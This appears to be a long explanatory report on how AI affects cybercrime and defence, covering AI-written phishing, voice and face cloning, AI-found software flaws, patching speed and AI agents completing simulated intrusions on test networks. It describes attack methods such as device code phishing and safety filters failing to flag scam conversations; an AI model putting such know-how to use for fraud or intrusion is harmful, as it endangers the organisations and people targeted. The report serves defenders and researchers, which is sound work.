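| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

AI personalisation less than doubled the click rate among staff with information about them online, the only staff who could receive personalised emails. These staff also clicked more on generic emails than other staff did, at rates averaging about 6% across the subgroups, so the apparent near-tripling of the click rate overstates the effect of personalisation.

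The human writer did far better, though only 24 people clicked and one person wrote all the emails. AI still cost less per click. Its emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. Each human-written email cost 64 cents, based on seven minutes of work at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding's team used. That is about $2.60 per click.

The use of small open-weight models probably kept the AI's click rate down, as did the staff's knowledge that a phishing exercise was coming. On the other hand, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through. This may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the team tested it. The study doesn't show how a 2026 frontier model would compare with a skilled person.

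More information about a target didn't always make the AI's emails more effective. Staff with the most material online were the least likely to click on its personalised emails, perhaps because the model turned rich profiles into vaguer messages. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when 180 American workers were shown AI-written phishing emails. The share who said they would click rose from 31.9% when an email named only their workplace to 43.0% when it also mentioned their job, a colleague and a shared project, but wrong details gave some emails away. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans that they never wrote. The participants knew the emails were fake, so these percentages don't predict real clicks.

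### What cheaper messages do to profits

Most clicks don't earn the attacker anything. Suppose, for illustration, that one tailored email in 2,000 ends in a theft. The expected income from an email is then the average amount stolen divided by 2,000. The table compares emails that cost £10 each, roughly the cost of half an hour of somebody's time, with emails that cost 10p.

| Target | Average theft | Expected income per email | Profit at £10 per email | Profit at 10p per email |
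|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | £5,000 | £2.50 | −£7.50 | £2.40 |
| Finance director | £100,000 | £50.00 | £40.00 | £49.90 |

Cutting the cost of tailoring a hundredfold adds £9.90 to the profit on every email, whoever receives it. Attacks on finance directors were already profitable, and now earn about a quarter more. Sending 10,000 tailored emails to ordinary employees would have lost the gang £75,000 but now earns it £24,000. Cheap tailoring therefore makes the most difference to people who weren't previously profitable to target, such as the wholesaler's accounts clerk.

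The gang still has to get the money past the bank's checks and launder it. If that costs £2,000 per theft, the expected income from an ordinary employee falls to £1.50 per email. Writing the emails more cheaply doesn't reduce the £2,000 cost. The response rate would probably also fall as people received more of these emails.

Heiding's team built a fuller model that included $16,120 to develop the tool. An AI campaign in this model needed between 2,859 and 54,123 targets to break even. The range is wide because the team had no good data on how often a click leads to a theft and borrowed its rates from legitimate marketing.

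### Cloned voices and faces

A voice-cloning program uses a model trained on recordings of many speakers. It turns a short sample of speech from the person being impersonated into numbers that describe their voice, then reads out any text in that voice. Other programs convert a fraudster's speech into the cloned voice in real time, so the fraudster can hold a conversation.

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices from two recordings each, using a service that costs as little as $5 a month. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and recognised the clones 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a much smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham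 and colleagues (2026) played scam calls to 22 people, who were right only 37.5% of the time.

The listeners in the larger study didn't know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) notes that a clone may be less convincing to somebody who knows the real voice well. That might help a finance director's spouse spot a clone of the director, but it is less likely to help a new employee who has met the director twice.

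Face-swapping software tracks a caller's expressions and reproduces them on an image of another person's face. Gressel's team found that scam compounds routinely used it in brief video calls to convince targets that the caller was who they claimed to be.

The best-known corporate case is a fraud against the British engineering company Arup in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, and suspected phishing. The employee set these doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about £20 million, before checking with head office. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had faked the other people on the call using existing footage.

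### Fake job applicants

Some fraudsters get access to an organisation by being hired. North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, and their wages help fund the regime. An accomplice in the employer's country often receives the company laptop and keeps it switched on, so the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to be local. In 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for running such an operation from her home. The operation placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million.

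AI can help a fraudulent job applicant with the photograph, the CV, the interview and then the job itself. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer after four video interviews. The applicant had used a stolen identity and an AI-altered stock photo, and the new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some North Korean workers seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without its model, Claude. If so, AI lets more people do this work, which used to require years of training. But the scheme still relies on stolen identities and accomplices, which employers can look for by checking documents and handing over laptops in person.

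### The 2025 attacks on British retailers

The attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, sometimes mentioned in discussions of AI, are better evidence of how well deception works without it. Intruders entered M&S's systems on 17 April 2025, and the company noticed two days later. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the intruders had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party, according to the Irish Examiner's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by 'sophisticated impersonation' of third-party*. M&S expected to lose £300 million in operating profit.

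Krebs on Security's *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (2025) links the attacks to a loose, English-speaking group that often poses as employees or contractors to get IT help desks to let it in. No evidence has emerged that the attackers used AI. They had little need for it, because a help-desk worker is unlikely to know what a particular employee sounds like, so they could call in their own voices. US prosecutors date the group's intrusions back to May 2022, according to Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026). The guilty pleas it reports concern a 2024 attack on Transport for London and do not establish who attacked the retailers.

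### Whether deception is AI's main contribution to cybercrime

Reports from Google and Anthropic don't support the common assumption that AI helps criminals mainly by improving their deceptions, though they don't rule it out. Google's analysts found that attackers most commonly use models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders using its models at every stage of an attack, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data, with phishing as only one part. The scam compounds fit the assumption, but deception is their whole business, so they are weak evidence of how other criminals use AI.

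They can't rule it out because deception is especially hard for AI companies to detect. A request for a friendly email looks harmless, and when Gressel's team tested three popular safety filters, none flagged any of the romance-baiting conversations. Companies also can't see what people do with open-weight models run on personal computers, and Czybik's team generated its personalised emails this way. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and that they aren't typical. Its separate analysis of 832 banned accounts, which a later section covers, also includes only people it caught.

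Even a complete count of requests wouldn't measure harm. A criminal might ask a model hundreds of coding questions and gain nothing, while one faked video call cost Arup £20 million.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting a fake

As fakes improve, companies need checks that work even when an employee is fooled. For logins, the best option is a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey or a hardware security key. Both use a secret, stored on a device, that works only with the genuine website's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Codes sent by text message are weaker because an employee who trusts a fake page will type the code into it.

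Attackers can still get round a passkey. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report used device code phishing, in which the attacker starts a sign-in on their own device and persuades the victim to approve it on the genuine site. The passkey doesn't prevent this because the victim is using the site's correct address. Companies can block this kind of sign-in for staff who don't need it. They also have to protect the help desk, because a caller could get into an account by persuading a technician to register a new passkey.

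Call-back checks protect against cloned voices. An employee who gets an unusual request hangs up and calls the supposed requester on a number from the company's own directory, not one given in the request. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office, but only after sending the money. A help desk can also call the employee or their manager on a number already on file before resetting a password.

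For large payments and changes to a supplier's bank details, a company can require approval from two people with separate logins. The second person must confirm the request independently, because two people who attended the same fake video call may both approve the payment.

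## Finding and exploiting software flaws, and the race to repair them

Confirming payments by phone won't protect the wholesaler if the gang gets in through a flaw in its software, because such an attack doesn't involve deceiving anyone. Finding a serious new flaw used to take a skilled person weeks or months. AI models now find them in large numbers, for software makers as well as attackers, so security depends heavily on how quickly people can repair them.

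### How a model looks for a flaw

Suppose the wholesaler's website lets customers download their invoices. An agent looking for flaws first reads the code to work out what it is supposed to do. It sees that the download page checks whether a visitor has logged in, and hypothesises that the page doesn't check whether the invoice belongs to that visitor. To test this, it runs a copy of the website, creates two customer accounts and tries to fetch one customer's invoice while logged in as the other. If the invoice arrives, the agent repeats the test, looks for a safeguard elsewhere that would block the request on the real site, and then writes a report.

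Older automated tools include fuzzers and static analysers. A fuzzer runs a program on millions of random or damaged inputs and records which ones make it crash. It is good at finding mistakes in how a program manages memory, and a crash is solid evidence that something is wrong. But it misses flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a web page sending out the wrong invoice. A static analyser searches code for patterns known to be risky, without running it. It catches many SQL injection flaws this way, but it misses flaws caused by a check that somebody forgot to write, because there is no pattern to match.

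According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, frontier models are especially good at finding logic errors, where the code runs properly but doesn't do what its developer intended. They still struggle with complicated permission rules in large companies' software. Models can also find memory flaws, and many teams combine methods. Microsoft's system uses more than 100 specialised agents to find suspicious code, examine it and check whether an attacker could exploit it, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026).

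AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* shows why the testing step matters so much. It compares three ways of using AI to search a test copy of AISI's own research platform for mistakes in the set-up. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest to start and produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings. It also took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to work out which warnings were real, and many were not exploitable in practice. An agent that could try things out and a researcher directing a model both gave more conclusive results, and both found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by combining five separate steps. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

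### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The largest public experiment in finding flaws with AI is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release at the time, so that they could check important software before attackers had anything similar. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join.

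Most of the partners' results are private, but Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on such software, and many of its maintainers are volunteers. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the flaws they checked to be real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4%.

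By November the total had reached 37,966. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and has tracked the project closely, calls the results a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It points out that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, just 15 more than in early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that some of the criticism rests on a narrow reading.

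| Anthropic's open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

The dashboard's count of fixed flaws, which includes fixes that maintainers published without replying to Anthropic, was 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). It rose by 208 over two months to 629, so VulnCheck's figure of 15 makes the project look more stalled than it is. Still, 629 is only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Most findings have yet to reach a maintainer because Anthropic can't check them fast enough.

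VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real, given the many duplicates and withdrawals. The rate covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total, and it counts duplicates as real. Counting duplicates is reasonable for measuring whether the model can recognise a flaw, but it makes the rate a weaker guide to how useful the reports are to maintainers.

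Maintainers have good reason to complain about the accuracy of AI-generated flaw reports. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare severity ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program used in a huge number of other products, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities. He confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. These reports came from a newer service that lets maintainers request unchecked findings, so they are probably less accurate than those Anthropic reviews before sending. Curl has also been examined unusually thoroughly.

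### Many more flaws, but few attacks

The number of publicly recorded flaws is also growing. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in mid-November that the main public catalogue had added more than 100,000 entries that year. The total for 2025 was 48,244. Each entry has a CVE number so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name.

The number of flaws Microsoft fixes in its monthly updates rose sharply in July 2026. ID.nl counted between 138 and 208 a month from April to June, then 621 in July, 398 in August, 972 in September and 1,415 in October. The October total was higher than that for all of 2025. Microsoft gives AI much of the credit for finding the flaws. Only one of the October flaws was already under attack, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

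Microsoft bundles its patches, so a company doesn't have to install 1,400 of them separately. But it often has to test the bundle first to make sure nothing else stops working, and more can go wrong with a larger bundle. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch to repair what its September updates had broken.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly than the number discovered. In the first half of 2026, published flaws rose by 45% and exploited flaws by 10%, according to VulnCheck figures reported in *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026). The share exploited fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. VulnCheck thinks most of the extra flaws were found by software makers examining their own products more thoroughly. If so, much of the increase is good news, because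 the makers are fixing flaws that already existed.

Flaws found with AI don't seem to attract more attacks than others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. But VulnCheck's list of these flaws depends on researchers saying that they used AI, which criminals have no reason to do. If a gang finds a flaw with AI and exploits it, the flaw is counted as exploited but not as found with AI.

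### A criminal group's zero-day

On 11 May 2026 Google's analysts described the first zero-day exploit they had seen in an attacker's hands that they believed was developed with AI. Several prominent cybercriminals were planning together to attack many organisations at once. Google found the exploit, a short program, while analysing code associated with their campaign.

The target was a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web page. The tool can require two-factor authentication, which asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The exploit let an intruder skip the second step, but the criminals still needed working login details for each victim. Stolen passwords are easy to buy, and the second step is meant to stop criminals from logging in with them.

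Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. The evidence came mainly from the program's style. It had detailed help menus, textbook formatting and many explanatory notes of the kind found in teaching material, which criminals have little reason to write for themselves. It also gave the flaw a severity score, and the model had apparently made that score up.

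This is strong evidence that a model wrote the program but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. The nature of the flaw also gives Google's conclusion some support. The tool was supposed to make everyone pass the second step, but its developer had built in an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have. A fuzzer would probably have missed this because nothing crashed, whereas a model reading the code could have noticed the contradiction.

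The criminals' AI had worked well enough, but their plan seems to have failed because Google found the exploit before they launched their campaign. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the two companies worked together to disrupt the operation. Google says only that this "may have prevented" the exploit's use, so some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

### The race as a series of delays

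After a defender discovers a flaw, the defender has to report it, the software's maker has to write and test a patch, and each customer has to install the patch before they are safe. Finders usually keep the details secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. An attacker who discovers the same flaw during this period has a zero-day.

Publishing the patch starts a second race, between customers installing it and attackers working out the flaw it fixes. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software, then exploit it against customers who haven't installed the patch. This comparison used to take skilled work, which gave customers some time.

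To see how much that time matters, suppose 10,000 organisations use a product and install a patch for it at a steady rate over 40 days. If attackers need 28 days to build an exploit, 7,000 organisations have installed the patch when the attacks begin. The other 3,000 face a total of 18,000 "organisation-days" of exposure, counting one for each day that an organisation is unpatched while a working exploit exists. The table shows what happens if attackers need only four hours.

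| Time until everyone has the patch | Attackers' time to an exploit | Unpatched when attacks begin | Organisation-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 28 days | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| 40 days | 4 hours | 9,960 | 198,000 |
| 8 days | 4 hours | 9,790 | 38,000 |
| 3 days | 4 hours | 9,440 | 13,000 |

Exposure rises elevenfold if attackers speed up and defenders don't. Installing patches five times faster still leaves more than twice the original exposure. To return to the original 18,000 organisation-days, every organisation would have to finish patching within about four days. Even then, over 9,000 would be unpatched when the attacks began, so they would need other protection for the first few days, such as a firewall rule that blocks the attack.

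The example also assumes that everyone installs the patch eventually. If 500 organisations never installed it, they would add 500 organisation-days of exposure every day. Within 36 days of the first attack, they would have added as much as the first row's total.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs perhaps 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The foundation that oversees PHP had known about an underlying flaw since 2024 but could not find a way to exploit or fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

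The security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026, at the foundation's request. On 11 August, a Calif researcher showed that an attack was possible. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, later found and reported both flaws independently. Infobae's *OpenAI detecta con IA dos fallas críticas de PHP* (2026) quotes Wiz as saying that one researcher with AI did in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months.

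This makes it riskier to postpone repairs. Developers leave many known bugs alone because exploiting them seems too difficult, and until recently that was often sensible. A Wiz researcher said the PHP bug had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Two teams found the flaws within weeks of each other, so an attacker with similar tools might well have found them too, although it is possible, as Tom's Hardware objects, that the flaws would have stayed harmless if nobody had applied AI to them.

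The repair took 71 days because it required major changes to PHP. During that time the researchers told a growing number of companies and governments about the flaw so they could prepare, which also made a leak more likely. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had protection running about nine hours before the announcement. Somebody posted details on a hacker forum on 20 October, and the foundation released the patches a day early. According to DT Next's *What Is PHP?*, Amazon later found that an unknown attacker had tried the exploit on one of its decoy systems four days before the patches came out.

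Once the PHP flaw was public, defenders had only minutes to repair it before attacks began. The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* reports that Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the end of the day. These figures include failed attempts, and many of the early exploits didn't work. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October, although Amazon described the flaw as "being broadly exploited".

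In Britain, 32 government services went offline while staff installed the patches, and four more were partly unavailable. The NCSC had advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them at once. Downing Street said that nobody had hacked the services and that no large public service was affected, according to LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'*.

### How fast attackers are now

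The PHP attacks were exceptionally fast, but published measurements of attackers' speed vary widely. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports a far more alarming figure from a website called the Zero-Day Clock. UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP* cites Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator who now heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, as saying that the time between a public demonstration of a flaw and its appearance in attackers' toolkits has shrunk from one or two months to hours or days.

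Daniel and VulnCheck disagree partly because they measure from different points. Daniel measures from when somebody publishes a demonstration, by which point most of the difficult work is done, while VulnCheck measures from when the flaw enters the catalogue. VulnCheck's median also includes flaws that attackers ignored for years before finding a use for them, so it can be 80 days even if attackers exploit the few flaws they want most within hours.

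VulnCheck's other figures show less acceleration. In the first half of 2026, 23.4% of the flaws known to be under attack were attacked on or before the day they were published, down from nearly 29% in 2025. The number attacked within a month of publication stayed at about 200. If AI were helping attackers to exploit every new flaw within hours, both figures should have risen sharply. However, they predate the autumn, and models have improved since.

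At least some defenders are also fixing flaws faster. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of the security-testing company Synack took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 the year before. Companies that pay for regular testing are probably quicker than most. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the government's time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That cut is roughly the difference between the second and third rows in the example above.

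By December, after new tests of OpenAI's latest models, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer was advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). Few organisations can test a large update that quickly, so many would have to accept some risk of breaking their own systems.

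### The UK government's trial

The UK government has also used frontier models to look for flaws in its own software. For a month, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations scanned code their departments had already published. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the results.

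Each team built its own method. One passed every project through six agents in turn, each of which challenged the previous agent's conclusions. A person then checked everything the agents had flagged. In one case an agent downgraded a warning after finding that a backup mechanism limited the danger. Another team ran traditional scanners first and gave their output to models as a list of leads. The models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which the scanners could not do.

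The teams reported 407 findings, including some critical flaws that could have let outsiders bypass a login or run their own code. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding.

That price excludes the cost of staff, who did much of the work. The teams already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place, but the Centre doesn't say how many findings were new or how many the scanners would have found alone. The trial shows that the method is cheap to try and finds some serious flaws, but not how much better it is than what departments did before.

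The practical lessons are more convincing because they match AISI's experience. Dividing the work into small, well-defined tasks mattered more than which leading model a team used, and agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. The Centre wrote in its summary that "Finding isn't the same as fixing". A second phase will involve more departments and code that isn't public.

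### Who gains

Defenders have some advantages. A software maker can test its product and fix flaws before release, so attackers never see them. It has the full source code, while attackers often have only the finished program. One repair can protect every customer who installs it. An attacker who finds a flaw benefits only until somebody else finds it, as happened to the criminals in Google's case. Patrick Garrity, who leads VulnCheck's tracking of Glasswing and is one of its harshest critics, thinks AI is currently more likely to help defenders than attackers.

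Attackers have different advantages. They need only one flaw they can exploit, whereas a maintainer has to read every report. They don't care whether an exploit disrupts the victim's other software, so they can skip the testing that slows a patch. They also don't have to coordinate with anyone, while the PHP repair took months of work by several companies and governments.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more seems to depend on who controls the software. Companies using one of Anthropic's public models to check their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By late May, maintainers in the open-source project had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The companies could change their own code, while many of the maintainers were volunteers dealing with reports from strangers.

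Sending maintainers a proposed repair with each report may therefore help more than sending them more reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which also funded the work on PHP, takes this approach by pairing security engineers with maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week, though someone still has to review each change.

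Finding flaws brings the least benefit for old equipment. PHP's developers no longer support versions before 8.2, although they made an exception and published source code fixes for some of them. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes forensics expert Hal Pomeranz on the many devices with PHP built in "that will never be patched". Their owners may not know that the devices contain PHP. For these devices, a new discovery only adds danger, because attackers learn about the flaw and nobody repairs it.

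The NCSC advises taking such systems offline. That is easy enough for a forgotten website, but harder for equipment that staff monitor remotely, such as the food companies' refrigeration controllers.

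## How far AI can carry out a whole intrusion by itself

Exploiting a flaw in an old device is only one stage of an attack. To lock up the wholesaler's computers, the gang would still have to gain an administrator's rights, move from machine to machine and find the backups. AI agents can now complete a whole attack of this kind by themselves in simulated networks that nobody is defending. They have done worse in a larger test that included some defences.

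### Why an intrusion is harder than its separate steps

An attacker's next step depends on what the earlier steps turned up. Suppose the gang's agent has got into the accounts clerk's computer. It finds 40 other machines, thousands of shared files and a few saved passwords, most of which are useless to it. If it tries a password too many times, the account locks, and the agent has to identify its own attempts as the cause and find another way. Hours later, it may need to link the server it has just reached to a password it found at the start and judged useless.

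Models are often good at individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but still fail at this kind of coordination. According to *CyScenarioBench*, a test by the security company Irregular, they commonly fail when they have to put tasks in order, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors.

Long chains also fail because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. Suppose an intrusion has 32 steps and the agent gets a single try at each, with the same chance *p* of success. Its chance of completing all 32 is *p*^32, which is about 19% if *p* is 95%, about 52% if *p* is 98%, and about 72% if *p* is 99%. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a large difference to whole attacks while hardly showing up in tests of single steps.

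Real agents usually get more than one try. When a command fails, the agent can read the error message, change something and run the command again. The table shows the chance of completing all 32 steps with different numbers of tries.

| Chance of success per try | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% | over 99.9% |
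| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and gets three tries does better than an agent that succeeds 99% of the time but gets a single try. But the table exaggerates the benefit of retrying, because it treats every try as independent. An agent that doesn't understand a step will probably fail it in the same way each time. It also can't undo some mistakes, such as crashing the only server that leads to the rest of the network. In a real company, each failed try also gives somebody another chance to notice the intrusion.

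### AISI's two cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people test attacks. Most of AISI's published results come from two ranges, called The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

The Last Ones imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it must find weaknesses, steal login details, use them to move between machines and finally reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all, up from its first estimate of 14.

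Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only 7 steps, but it has been harder for models than The Last Ones. The agent has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 | No full completions; best run 22 of 32 steps | No full completions; best run 3 of 7 steps |
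| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No full completions |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No full completions |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The first row comes from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. When AISI stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps.

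The step counts overstate how close the models came to a full attack. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take an expert 14 hours, with about 6 hours for the 22 steps completed in the best run and 8 hours for the last 10. The last 10 steps would therefore take about three times as long on average as the earlier ones.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 under the same limit of 100 million tokens. The seven attempts that fell short must have averaged about 18 steps, so they typically stopped a little over halfway through. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level single-skill tasks, so it was much better at using individual skills than at combining them.

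Anthropic had expected a competitor to need another 6 to 18 months to release a model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 came out within a few weeks. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and later reported 3 of 10. Both GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, so their failures are little evidence of how well they could attack industrial equipment.

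In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both ranges. If every step of The Last Ones were equally hard and allowed only one try, a fairly small rise in the success rate per step, from 96.3% to 98.4%, would be enough to raise completions from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. The difference could also be luck, because ten attempts are very few. A model that completes 3 of 10 might have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The stronger evidence of progress is that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. However, Cooling Tower is a simulation and may leave out physical obstacles to attacking real industrial equipment, which a later section covers.

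### Results from later models

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the range once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. By then, four closed models on public release had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' outside safeguards to measure what the models could do, so ordinary customers would get less help from them with an intrusion.

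With an average of 28.5 out of 32 steps already completed, The Last Ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Progress may also be uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Claude Mythos 5 as only modestly better than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on cyber benchmarks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its own risk framework. A model gets this rating if it can find zero-days in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a whole attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

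OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports on the Astra model's ability to build exploits. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently published flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full administrator rights on a well-protected operating system.

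This is a major advance on a step that often blocks attackers. An agent that can make its own exploits doesn't need to find a machine with a known, unpatched flaw. But the examples don't show an agent choosing which of several hundred machines to attack, or staying unnoticed for a week while doing so.

### How success grows with the computing budget

Every token that a model reads or writes costs money, so testers limit how many it can use in each attempt. The model rereads its instructions and its record of earlier work every time it decides what to do, and each rereading counts towards the limit. Most of the 100 million tokens in a long attempt may therefore come from rereading.

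Limits on a model's computing budget used to make little difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that older models lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from failures, so a larger budget mostly led to more failed work. Newer models, from about November 2025, could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They were helped by compaction, in which a model summarises its record when it becomes too long to take in at once, then continues from the summary.

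On AISI's shorter tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 5 million tokens to 10 million therefore helps about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, though the second increase takes five times as many extra tokens. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the whole attack on The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

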